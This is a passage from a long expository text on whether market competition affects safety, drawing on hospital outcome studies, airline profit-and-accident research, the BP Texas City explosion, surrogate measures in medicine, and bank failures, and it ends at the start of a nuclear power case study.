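Asking patients how they feel avoids some problems of hospital records. Black describes a study by Yan Feng and colleagues that used patients' reports before and after hip replacement at 337 hospitals in 2010. The study found no significant effect of competition. But it covered only one year, so it could not compare hospitals before and after the reform, and the questionnaires did not exist before 2009. Skellern later used several years of these reports. He found smaller gains where competition was stronger, but the effect was no longer significant once he allowed for permanent differences between hospitals.

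Results for cancer are more favorable. *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes*, a study of rectal cancer surgery, cites earlier research in which men who had prostate surgery in areas with more competing hospitals were less likely to return to hospital as emergencies. Women with breast cancer were also more likely to have immediate reconstruction at the most competitive hospitals. Cancer patients may well be choosier than hip patients, which gives hospitals more reason to improve but also makes selection a bigger concern.

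The review *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* calls the evidence from the United States and Britain mixed but reports that most well-done studies find that competition improves outcomes. Counting studies gives the most weight to the conditions researchers study most, and they have mostly studied heart attacks. A more recent review, *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, treats the harm to hip and knee patients as compatible with the gains in emergencies, which is probably the better reading. The reform seems to have affected different patients differently, which a single average would hide.

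### What to check when customers choose

Selection is a problem wherever customers differ in ways that affect the outcome being measured. Careful drivers may prefer cars with good crash ratings, and those cars will then have fewer deaths per mile even if the ratings don't predict how safe a car is.

A useful study describes the patients before and after the change, separately for markets with many hospitals and markets with few. If their recorded characteristics shifted, unrecorded ones may have shifted too. It also helps to compare the estimates with and without adjustment for patient characteristics. If adjusting for age and diagnosis doubles the estimated effect, adjusting for an unrecorded characteristic might double it again or eliminate it.

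Researchers who avoid the problem by studying people who cannot choose need evidence that what happens to those people depends on what the sellers compete over. Researchers who use a statistical correction instead need a variable that, like distance in the hospital study, influences the choice without influencing the outcome. A variable that works in one market can fail in another. Distance is a poor candidate for schools, for example, because ambitious parents move house to be near a good one.

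Finally, a study's results can depend on whether it groups people by where they live or by where they were treated. In the invented example at the start of this section, death rates at the two hospitals moved apart after the reform, but the number of deaths stayed at 28 among city residents and 28 among country residents. Sorting can move deaths from one hospital's record to another's, but it cannot change the number of deaths among an area's residents unless it also changes the care they get.

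## Firms that enter, leave or lose money

Many critics of airline deregulation argued that competition lowers profits and that airlines with low profits cut corners on safety. Rose and others have concentrated on the second claim, but the argument depends on both. Researchers also face a sorting problem like the one in hospitals. Airlines that lose money often merge or close, and new ones take their place, so the mix of airlines in the data changes along with profits.

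### Does competition lower profits?

More rivals usually mean lower prices, but profit also depends on costs. Bylow and Savage estimated that deregulation lowered air fares by 8.6%. An airline with $100 of revenue and $95 of costs has an operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) of 5%. If its fares fall by 8.6% and nothing else changes, it loses $3.60 on revenue of $91.40, a margin of about −4%. If it also cuts its costs by 8.6%, its margin is still 5%.

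Deregulation can raise profits, as it did for American railways, and profits also fall for reasons unrelated to competition. Among 26 airlines that Rose followed from 1981 to 1986, the average margin was about 2% at the large and medium ones and −0.8% at the small ones. Those years included a recession and the aftermath of the air traffic controllers' strike, so the low margins alone don't show how much competition reduced profits.

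### Rose's estimate

An airline that is short of money may be less safe for several reasons. It may be tempted to skimp on safety because bankruptcy would protect it from victims' claims, and it may be unable to borrow for newer aircraft. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, adds a less cynical reason, which he credits to Nance. A head of maintenance has trouble resisting a budget cut because nobody can say how much risk any one cut adds.

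But a failing airline also has a reason to be careful. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) points out that such airlines usually merge with or sell themselves to another airline, and that a recent crash would lower the price.

In her 1990 study of 35 airlines, Rose related each airline's accidents in one year to its operating margin the year before. She adjusted for departures, flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and whether it was Alaskan, since Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere. She also let the average accident rate differ from year to year, so that changes affecting every airline equally, such as better aircraft or a strike, could not produce the result.

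Her estimate for the margin is −0.969 (standard error 0.537), so each extra percentage point of margin goes with about 1% fewer accidents. A margin 7.6 points higher, a typical difference in her data, goes with 7.4% fewer, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The estimate is imprecise. For the same 7.6 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% fewer accidents to 0.6% more. Savage notes that the result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The estimated effect on fatal accidents is larger. In her later survey, Rose calculates that a margin 5 points higher goes with about 5% fewer accidents overall but over 15% fewer fatal ones.

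She also divided the airlines by size. Small airlines had fewer than 75,000 departures a year and large ones more than 225,000. The table gives the change in accidents for each extra point of margin, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares each airline only with its own average.

| Size | Airlines | Comparing all airlines | Comparing each airline with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
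| Small | 15 | −2.3% (1.9) | −2.8% (0.9) |
| Medium | 14 | −0.9% (0.8) | −1.8% (0.6) |
| Large | 6 | 0.0% (1.0) | −0.7% (0.6) |

The link is strongest at small airlines, and there is no clear link at large ones. In the accident data, the differences between the three size groups could be due to chance. The differences are much clearer in reported incidents, but airlines do not all report incidents equally well. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors may watch them more closely. She left out commuter airlines for lack of data, so even her small airlines were big for the industry.

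### Accidents that cause losses

An accident costs an airline money through repairs, claims, higher insurance premiums and lost passengers. Investors expect these losses, and airline shares fell by 1.3% on average on the first trading day after a fatal accident with passengers aboard. Low profits can therefore be a result of accidents rather than a cause. To avoid this problem, Rose used the previous year's profit margin, since a crash in 1975 cannot reduce profits in 1974.

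Using the previous year's margin does not help if the same trouble lasts for more than a year. Suppose bad training causes one accident in 1974 and another in 1975. The first accident lowers the airline's margin for 1974. In Rose's analysis, that low margin then seems to predict the 1975 accident, although bad training caused both accidents.

Such cases probably explain only a little of the link, because an airline's excess accidents in one year barely carried over to the next. Evans, another economist, compared accidents with margins in the same year at about 100 airlines and got nearly the same estimate as Rose, so the immediate cost of accidents probably does not distort the comparison much.

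### Managers who are good at both

Some airlines may have better managers, who make them both more profitable and safer. Suppose Airline A has a margin of 8% and 2 accidents per million departures, while Airline B has a margin of 2% and 6 accidents per million. Comparing the two suggests that profit prevents accidents. But if B's margin rises to 5% for several years and its accident rate stays the same, the extra money has made no difference.

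Airline fixed effects deal with this by comparing each airline's good years with its own bad years, which removes any lasting difference between airlines, such as the quality of their managers or the difficulty of their routes. When Rose added these fixed effects, the estimated link between profit and safety became stronger and more precise. This is good evidence that permanent differences in management do not explain her result.

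Fixed effects cannot remove differences that change over time. A new chief executive may neglect both finances and maintenance, or an airline may expand too fast, lose money and use inexperienced pilots. In either case, accidents would follow low profits even if the shortage of money did not cause them.

Neglecting maintenance can also raise profits for a while. An airline that cuts maintenance spending by 2% of its revenue raises its profit margin by 2 percentage points until something breaks. If this happened often, accidents would tend to follow profitable years, and Rose's estimate would understate the harm done by a shortage of money.

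### Airlines that disappear

Eleven of Rose's 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, most of them through a merger or acquisition. Nine entered scheduled interstate service after 1978.

When firms exit, a researcher who studies only the survivors can be misled. In an invented example, ten profitable airlines each have 3 accidents per million departures. Of ten struggling airlines, four have 7 per million and six have 2, so they average 4. If the four with the higher rate close, the other six average 2 and appear safer than the profitable airlines.

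Rose largely avoids this mistake because she includes the airlines that left, until they did so. Exits can still bias her estimate of the link between losses and accidents, because nobody knows how safe an airline that merged at its weakest would have been after another year of losses. If the most dangerous airlines left first, her estimate is too low. If buyers preferred struggling airlines with clean records, the struggling airlines that remained were unusually dangerous, and her estimate is too high. Eleven exits are too few to tell which effect was stronger.

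The new airlines add little to the comparison of good and bad years, because each appears in the data for at most eight years.

### Are new airlines more dangerous?

Entry was one of the main ways deregulation increased competition, so the safety of new airlines matters whether or not they made money. Findings on their safety depend on which accidents researchers count. Rose describes several studies that found new airlines no worse, or even better, than established ones on accidents of all kinds. Kanafani and Keeler found no significant difference for 25 new airlines from 1982 to 1985. Evans estimated that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents as comparable established ones, perhaps because inspectors watched the new ones more closely.

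The newer jet airlines had a higher rate of fatal accidents, however. Oster and Zorn counted 0.90 per million departures at these airlines from 1979 to 1985, compared with 0.22 at the established ones. Most of the newer airlines had no fatal accidents, but a few with very bad records raised the average. The newer group also had almost four times as many accidents due to pilot error as the largest established airlines. This fits Rose's finding that airlines with more experience have fewer fatal accidents, although experience made little difference to accidents overall.

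The result also depends on which airlines count as new. Most studies group People Express, Pacific Southwest and World Airlines as entrants, but of the three, only People Express began flying after deregulation. Pacific Southwest had flown within California since 1948, and World had operated charter flights. If the concern is inexperience, Pacific Southwest hardly belongs in the group. Including World, which had two accidents on very few flights, makes the group's accident rate much higher.

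*An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents* (1991) reports that almost all of the dozens of jet airlines formed after deregulation had closed, and that their collective safety record had been worse than that of other airlines. A study of the airlines still flying in 1991 would have missed nearly all of them.

New firms' safety records can differ from one wave of entry to the next. According to Savage, airlines that entered in the early 1980s did not have noticeably worse records than established ones, but those that entered in the early 1990s did.

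### Other tests of profit and safety

In her 1987 paper, Rose looked for a link between profits and accidents in figures for the whole American industry from 1956 to 1984, but found none. Accidents were slightly more common after profitable years, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. The finding still matters because critics of deregulation were making a claim about the whole industry, while Rose's later result comes from comparing airlines with each other and comparing the same airline's good and bad years.

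In the same paper's comparison of individual airlines, a margin 10 points higher was associated with about 3% fewer accidents, with a standard error of about 3 points. Her 1990 estimate is about three times as large. The later study deserves more weight because it covered more airlines and years and used a statistical model better suited to small counts, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the method.

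Direct measures of safety spending are also hard to interpret. Airlines that spent more on maintenance per mile had more accidents in most periods. This is probably because international airlines had both higher maintenance costs and more accidents, so the correlation is not good evidence that maintenance causes accidents.

Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, measured financial health by bond ratings, the grades that agencies give companies for their ability to repay debt. An airline with a rating one full letter better had a 10% lower chance of a mishap, on average. Ratings have the advantage of reflecting more than one year's profit. But agencies also judge a company's management and prospects, so good management could explain both the better rating and the lower risk. Past accidents could also explain the result if they led agencies to lower an airline's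 rating.

Savage reports that an update of Rose's work, covering 30 American airlines from 1980 to 2002, again found more accidents at less profitable airlines and again found no significant link among the largest ones. A study of 120 Canadian airlines by Dionne and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Rose's. Among the smaller airlines, those with higher profit margins had more accidents, and those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. This would be expected if some airlines raised their profits by skimping on maintenance. Yet smaller airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were also less safe, which suggests that severe financial trouble harms safety.

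Sinha (2007), in *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA*, used causality tests, which usually check whether past profits help to predict accidents once past accidents are taken into account. When he tested profit and accidents as a pair, he found that profit had no effect. But he also reports some evidence that profitability and growth in the share of seats filled affect accidents. When accidents are few, failing to find an effect with this kind of test does little to rule one out. Even a positive result would show only that profits change before accidents do, which doesn't prove that profits affect accidents.

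The relationship between profit and safety may be nonlinear. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents in that period. According to his university, BYU, he found the highest risk at airlines close to their profit targets, while those far above or far below their targets had fewer accidents. A manager just short of a target may be tempted to save a little on safety, whereas one far short of it gains nothing from a small saving. If Madsen is right, the contradictory results are less surprising, because higher profits will appear to increase risk in a sample where most airlines are well below their targets and to reduce it in a sample where most are above them.

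*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) used international data on 372 airlines and found, according to Education News Canada (2024), a clear relationship between accidents and an airline's financial health and management. This result doesn't separate the effect of money from that of good management. Differences between countries add another problem, because a poor country may have both weak airlines and badly equipped airports. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) therefore included each country's legal and economic conditions in its analysis.

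### Fuel prices as an outside shock

A better test would use a change in profits that neither accidents nor managers could have caused. Changes in fuel prices come close to providing one. They affect profits because fuel accounts for 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs, and a crash does not change the price of oil.

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, applied this idea to monthly American data from June 1990 to December 2014, which included 1,628 accidents and serious incidents. He adjusted for changes in traffic, flight length and the share of international flights, and for interest rates, stock market volatility and industrial production. When fuel prices rose by 10%, there were 8% to 9% more accidents and incidents three months later. A typical month had five, so this is roughly one more every two months.

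One weakness is that Stamolampros found a significant effect only with a delay of exactly three months. With no delay, or a delay of one or two months, the estimates were close to zero or pointed to fewer accidents. If fuel prices had no effect, there would be only about a 3% chance that one of the four tests would give a result this strong, so luck is not the most likely explanation. He argues, plausibly, that airlines take time to respond to higher costs, but this does not explain why the effect should appear so suddenly.

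The season might explain some of it, because he did not adjust for the time of year. If fuel prices tend to rise in spring and storms injure more passengers in summer, accidents will follow price rises by about three months even if airlines are as careful as before.

An outside shock is also useful only if it affects accidents solely through profits. Stamolampros himself notes that expensive fuel may lead airlines to carry less reserve fuel, which leaves pilots with fewer choices in an emergency. A profitable airline might do the same.

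Stamolampros's figures suggest that profits are not the whole explanation. In data on 25 airlines, a 10% rise in fuel prices lowered profit margins by about 1 point in the next quarter. By Rose's estimate, a 1-point drop in margin should raise accidents by about 1%, or nearly 3% at small airlines. Stamolampros found an increase of about 8%. Either fuel prices also affect safety in other ways, or at least one of the estimates is far off.

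To find out whether managers' decisions were responsible, he looked at workplace safety violations at airlines. Violations per inspection rose after fuel prices did, and they helped to explain the additional accidents, while employees' job satisfaction did not. This supports his view that managers cut corners. But the comparison was uneven, because he had only 80 months of data on satisfaction, compared with 286 on violations.

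### Multiplying the two links

None of these results shows how competition affects safety. Rose writes that her result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation". She explains that a conclusion about deregulation would require knowing how it changed profits and whether airlines had provided too much or too little safety before it.

Competition can also affect safety without changing profits. It may bring in inexperienced airlines, or let passengers switch away from a careless one. The total effect on safety combines all of these effects, so the effect through profits could be harmful even if the total is not.

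Stamolampros offers a more direct test, because he also measured market concentration. Accidents and incidents were nearly 3% lower in months when concentration rose by 1%, which would suggest that competition reduces safety. The result is not quite significant in his main model, though it is in some of his others. The effect also appears suspiciously quickly, since a merger could hardly improve maintenance enough to prevent accidents in the same month, whereas a change in the seasonal timetable could easily affect both concentration and accidents.

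A rough estimate of the harm done through profits comes from multiplying the two links. Suppose competition lowered margins by 3 points. This is an assumption, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Rose's estimate then implies

3 × 0.969 ≈ 2.9% more accidents

At the 1980s rate of about 18 accidents a year, this would mean one more accident every two years. If her larger estimate for fatal accidents is right, they would rise by about 9%, or one more about every five years.

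Such an effect could be real and still be impossible to see in the industry's record. By the power formula used for accident counts earlier, detecting a 3% rise takes

7.85 × 2.03 / 0.03² ≈ 17,700 accidents

or some 18,000, before competition increased and slightly more afterwards. At 18 accidents a year, that is about a thousand years on each side. Counting only fatal accidents would not help, because although their rise would be larger, they are so rare that the study would still need about 900 years.

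The 2.9% is uncertain even if the 3 points are exactly right, because the 95% confidence interval for Rose's coefficient allows anything from 6% more accidents to very slightly fewer. The harm might also fall mainly on one group of passengers. If small airlines operated 10% of flights and their margins fell by 10 points while other airlines' margins stayed the same, Rose's estimate for small airlines would imply about 32% more accidents among them but only about 3% more across the industry.

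By the same calculation, margins would have to fall by about 19 points to raise accidents by 20%, an increase large enough to notice. That fall is two and a half times the typical difference in Rose's data. Her estimate therefore gives no reason to expect a visible rise in accidents after 1978, so the lack of one is not evidence against it.

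## Why frequent, visible harms are a poor test for rare, hidden catastrophes

When accidents are too rare to study directly, researchers have to use a proxy, a more common outcome that stands in for the one they cannot measure. They might count hard landings instead of plane crashes, or workers' injuries instead of explosions.

A frequent harm is a valid proxy for how competition affects the risk of a catastrophe only if competition moves both in the same direction, through the same causes. Suppose several companies compete to maintain the lifts in office buildings. Tenants complain when a door sticks, but nobody notices a worn brake. If competition leads the companies to hire better mechanics, both doors and brakes improve, and the number of stuck doors is a fair proxy for the risk that a lift will fall. If it leads them to repair doors faster and skip the brake tests, stuck doors become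 rarer while a fall becomes more likely.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Small failures can be a poor proxy for disasters even if firms with more small failures also have more disasters. People often defend proxies by citing such correlations, but medical researchers have learned to distrust that argument. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in heart attack survivors, in which 755 patients received one of two such drugs and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high among the patients taking the drugs.

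Cancer research offers a less extreme example. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumors are eliminated by the drugs have less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events that other patients have. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's success at eliminating tumors explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. Doctors could use tumor elimination to predict which patients were in danger, but not to judge which drug was better. Similarly, small failures may show which firms are dangerous without showing how competition affects that danger.

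Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such a mismatch, and each has a counterpart in industry:

- A treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the proxy. Skipped brake tests do this in the lift example.
- Something else may drive both outcomes. Bad managers may cause both small failures and disasters, but if competition reduces the small failures without improving the managers, the risk of disaster stays the same.
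- People react to the proxy. Doctors treat a patient more aggressively if the tumor survives the first drugs, and inspectors may likewise visit firms with many small failures and leave the others alone.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) describes another danger that the statistician VanderWeele identified. A treatment may change the proxy in one group of people, while the proxy affects the outcome in a different group. Competition might reduce small failures at large firms, where backup systems make them harmless, but not at small firms, where such failures lead to disasters.

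*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out a misleading proxy. Applied to a case in which small failures have fallen, they are roughly these:

1. Firms with fewer small failures have a lower risk of disaster.
2. Competition reduces small failures.
3. Among firms with the same number of small failures, those facing competition have no higher risk of disaster than those without it.

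Ordinary accident data can test the second condition. The other two require records of disasters, and researchers turned to a proxy because they lack such records. Cancer researchers can check their proxies because they can eventually count deaths. Buyse and colleagues examined eight trials with 21,480 patients and found that, for one type of early breast cancer, a treatment's effect on the time patients live without a relapse predicts its effect on survival well.

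Even a proxy that passes such a check can stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a drug's effect on tumor growth explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival across ten early trials, but only 46% across a later set of 22. More treatments had become available to patients whose tumors grew back, which may have weakened the link. A proxy for safety in an industry could fail similarly when firms adopt new technology.

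### How a study can miss the larger harm

In this invented example, competition reduces small failures by 20% but makes a disaster more likely. Each small failure causes 1 unit of harm, and each disaster causes 100,000.

| Per firm and year | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures | 50 | 40 |
| Cost of small failures | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of a disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
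| Expected cost of disasters | 100 | 150 |
| Total expected cost | 150 | 190 |

Suppose a researcher follows ten firms for ten years before competition begins and ten years afterwards. Small failures fall from about 5,000 to 4,000, a drop far too large to be due to chance. There is a 78% probability that no disaster happens in either period. If none does, the researcher will report that competition made the industry safer, even though the expected harm has risen by 40 per firm per year.

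A disaster during the study might not correct the mistake. There is a 13% chance that disasters happen only after competition begins, and an 8% chance that they happen only before. In the second case, competition would look even better than it did from the small failures alone.

A study would need about 79 disasters in the first period to detect the rise reliably, according to the power formula for accident counts. Each period would therefore have to cover some 79,000 firm-years, or nearly 800 years for an industry of 100 firms. The rule of three, which sets an upper limit on the risk after a clean record, does not help either, because the limit after 100 firm-years without a disaster is still 30 disasters per 1,000 firm-years.

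In this example, competition reduces losses from small failures by 10 per firm per year. A rise in the risk of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 would cancel that benefit. Anyone who uses the small failures to judge overall safety therefore has to be confident that the risk of disaster did not rise by even a tenth.

### Why market pressure weakens when harm is rare

The optimistic case for competition relies on customers leaving unsafe sellers, which they can do when harm is frequent. A commuter whose train is late one morning in ten will soon find out whether the rival bus is more punctual. But nobody can learn from personal experience that one airline crashes once in 5 million flights and another once in 10 million.

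Repeat customers give a firm a reason to be careful because it has future sales to lose. Suppose a firm can save $1 million a year by skimping on safety but would lose $50 million in future business if customers found out. If skimping leads to a visible failure one year in ten, the expected loss is $5 million a year, so skimping does not pay. If it leads to a failure once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is only $50,000 a year. The lost business would then have to exceed $1 billion to deter the firm, which may be more than the firm is worth.

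Rose notes that employees and insurers, like customers, care about an airline's risks, so a safer airline may pay lower wages and insurance premiums. But if the airline knows more about its risks than these groups do, these pressures may not lead it to spend the right amount on safety.

Managers themselves learn less about rare harms than about frequent ones. If a plant has a small failure every week, its managers soon find out whether a new procedure works. In the invented example, a firm has a 99.0% chance of a decade without a disaster before competition and a 98.5% chance afterwards, so its managers will almost certainly see no disaster in either case.

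Insurers could in principle monitor safety on everyone's behalf, but they need claims to set accurate prices. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined insurance for American nuclear reactors, whose owners then paid an average of about $800,000 a year for private cover against damage to the public. They calculate that even if administration took 60% of the premium, the price implied a 0.9% yearly chance of a serious accident, at least thirty times the safety regulator's estimate for an average plant. Either the insurance was very expensive to administer, or insurers and regulators disagreed enormously about the danger. Engineers' estimates of the yearly chance of a meltdown at particular plants also ranged from 0.0002% to 0.1%.

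The insurers did adjust premiums for a reactor's safety record, but the discount was at most 20% and the surcharge at most 30%. The largest surcharge on an average premium was therefore $240,000 a year, while Dubin and Rothwell assume that the first utilities to install a new set of safety systems would pay $17 million.

The law at that time also capped what reactor owners and their insurers paid for damage to the public, at about $660 million. All owners together would contribute $500 million of this, at up to $5 million per reactor, so the owner of the wrecked reactor would contribute no more than the others. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how long a utility would wait to install the new safety systems, given that their price was falling and the regulator had set no deadline. They estimated 3.8 years under the existing law. Raising the contribution to $65 million per reactor shortened the wait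 only to 3.6 years, but charging 30% less to utilities that had installed the systems shortened it to 1.7 years. These figures come from a model, not from utilities' behavior, but they suggest that making a charge depend on risk can matter far more than making it large.

Bankruptcy caps a firm's liability in any industry. Suppose each firm in the invented example has assets of 10,000 and pays for all the harm it causes until they run out. Before competition, it expects to pay 50 a year for small failures and 10 for disasters; afterwards, it expects to pay 40 and 15. Its expected payments fall from 60 to 55 while the total expected harm rises from 150 to 190, so the firm has no financial reason to undo the change.

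Owners have a stronger motive to prevent a disaster that would destroy their firm's own property, and the weakest motive when most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Dubin and Rothwell point out that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made it clear that a nuclear accident could cost the utility more than it cost the public.

Delay weakens all these incentives. A manager who postpones maintenance saves money this year, but the pipe may not burst until a successor has taken over. Even if the extra risk begins immediately, a manager who runs one of the example's firms for three years has less than a 0.5% chance of being in charge when a disaster happens.

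Firms can also share a weakness. If every refinery buys the same faulty valve, customers cannot switch to a refinery without it, and comparing refineries will not reveal the fault. Observing twenty refineries for ten years would give 200 firm-years of data on only one valve design.

### Injury rates at Texas City

The managers of BP's refinery in Texas City relied on the rate of workplace injuries as a proxy for safety, and in July 2004 they told a senior BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". On March 23, 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured another 180.

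According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. An alarm for high liquid levels did not sound. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

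Injuries and explosions have largely different causes. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which covers leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failed alarms. A company can improve personal safety with handrails and seat belts while its pipes rust. The panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of good process safety at all five of its American refineries.

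Other figures were getting worse at Texas City. Releases of hazardous material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery's on-time completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95% to 79%, which its process safety manager linked to a 2003 decision to stop counting these tasks toward bonuses. Three workers died in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recorded injury.

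According to the Board, BP's leaders considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had fallen. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

Competition may have contributed to the pressure to cut costs. BP had compared the refinery with others of similar size and complexity, found that it spent more on maintenance, and set a goal of cutting that spending by 25%. But the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so it was not struggling to stay in business. Consultants who interviewed the staff that winter concluded that managers found it more acceptable to put off repairs because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

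The Texas City refinery shows that experienced managers with a great deal of data can rely on the wrong measure for years, though one case cannot show how competition affects explosions or how often low injury rates mislead. Even after the explosion, an adviser to the American Petroleum Institute defended the industry's safety in Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* by citing 1.1 injuries per 100 refinery workers in 2008, compared with 5 in all manufacturing. A former investigations manager at the Safety Board replied that Texas City had also had a very low injury rate.

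### Counts that depend on who reports

Near-misses and leaks resemble a disaster more than a sprained ankle does, but they are counted only if someone reports them. Before the explosion, the stack at Texas City had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. A business plan from the week before the explosion warned that the site was not reporting all incidents because staff feared the consequences.

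In Rose's airline data, international flights had almost no reported incidents but a 35% higher risk of an accident than comparable domestic flights. A researcher who used reported incidents as a proxy for accident risk would wrongly conclude that international flights were very safe. Incidents on international flights were probably underreported, but Rose cannot rule out a real difference in incident rates, and her incident data cover a much shorter period than her accident data.

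Her results for large airlines are also ambiguous. These airlines reported more incidents after profitable years, while small and medium ones reported fewer. Higher profits may have made large airlines more careless, or may have paid for better reporting.

Competition can distort counts of near-misses, just as it can distort records of workplace violations, because a firm that fears losing customers has a reason not to disclose its near-misses.

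### When small failures do predict large ones

Some small failures are the early steps of a disaster. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The Safety Board considers the final startup similar in kind to these, but more serious. Counting these episodes would have given far better warning than the injury rate did.

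*Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that earlier incidents also foreshadowed all three major nuclear reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Many of these incidents happened at another plant or even in another country. For example, a flood struck the French plant at Le Blayais in 1999, twelve years before a tsunami flooded Fukushima. A study that looks for warnings only within the same firm would miss such cases.

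This evidence is limited because investigators who start with a disaster and look backwards will nearly always find a warning. To know how well a warning predicts disaster, they would also have to count the times the same warning appeared and no disaster followed.

Even a genuine early step is a reliable proxy only if the remaining safeguards work as well as before. Suppose liquid rises too high in a tower ten times a year. The alarm fails in 1 case out of 100, and when it does, an emergency drain also fails in 1 case out of 100. The expected number of disasters is

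10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

Now competition makes the operators more careful, so liquid rises too high only five times a year. But the company also saves money by testing the alarm less often, and it now fails in 1 case out of 25:

5 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year

The risk has doubled even though there are half as many warning signs. A researcher who also recorded how often the alarm failed its tests would have noticed the increase.

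After Texas City, the oil and chemical industries developed a voluntary standard for this kind of record. The standard has four tiers of indicators, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, ranging from serious releases to early signs such as weaknesses in safety systems. Only the two tiers closest to an accident have standard definitions and rates, so companies cannot easily compare their early signs.

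A fall in small failures is good evidence that the risk of disaster has fallen when those failures are part of the sequence of events that leads to disaster, people report them consistently, and researchers also measure the safeguards that keep them from escalating.

### Bank failures as a counterexample

Bank failures are rare and can spread to other banks, and a bank's bad loans can look sound for years. Economists have still been able to study directly whether competition makes such failures more likely, without relying on small, visible harms.

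Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks did not run into serious trouble until the early 1980s. He argued that competition had reduced the value of a bank's right to stay in business, and that banks with less to lose took greater risks and kept less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Depositors did not restrain them because the government insured deposits, and it charged banks a fixed rate for this insurance regardless of their risk. The working-paper version tested the idea on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986.

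Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, call the evidence "mixed" and show that, in theory, competition can also make banks safer. A bank without rivals can charge more for loans, which may push borrowers into taking more risk. A business that borrows at 5% can make money from a safe project that returns 8%, but if it has to borrow at 10%, it needs a riskier project with a higher possible return. Competition would then make banks safer by lowering loan rates, so that their borrowers take less risk.

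The studies may conflict partly because of how they measure risk and competition. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal write in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006) that most of the studies used a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both.

Proxies can mislead in banking too. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition can lead banks to choose safer loans and still make the banks more likely to fail. Suppose a bank earns a margin of 4% and fails if its loan losses exceed that, which happens in 2 years out of 100. Competition cuts the margin to 2%, and the bank responds by making safer loans. Losses on these loans exceed 4% in only 1 year out of 100, but they exceed 2% in 5 years out of 100. The bank's annual risk of failure has risen from 2% to 5%, but a researcher who measured only the quality of loans would conclude that it had fallen.

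Simple comparisons of towns are confounded because prosperous towns attract both new banks and more borrowing, as the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics explains.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, a 2022 draft by Carlson, Correia and Luck, avoids this problem by using a nineteenth-century American banking rule. The rule required twice as much capital to open a bank in a town of more than 6,000 people. Towns just below and just above that threshold should otherwise have been much alike, but new banks needed less capital to enter the smaller ones. Banks in towns with lower barriers lent more, and the local economy grew, but those banks also took more risk and were more likely to default.

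This is the most convincing of these studies because the rule, not the local economy, determined how hard it was to enter. But a capital rule can affect a bank's safety directly as well as through competition. The period also predates federal deposit insurance, so Keeley's explanation for the 1980s cannot be complete.

The study was possible because the country had many separate banking markets and enough individual bank defaults to compare them. Nationwide panics were much rarer. Comparing towns can show which banks were more likely to fail, but not whether competition made panics more frequent, because a panic could hit towns on both sides of the 6,000 line at once.

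## A worked case: from airlines and railways to nuclear power

Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to show whether competition makes them more likely, so researchers must use evidence from elsewhere. In 2001, when many states were opening their electricity markets to competition, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that did this. Bier, of the University of Wisconsin, and four co-authors used the history of American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power to predict how competition might affect reactor safety. Economists later measured what happened at the American plants, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome.

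### Choosing industries to learn from

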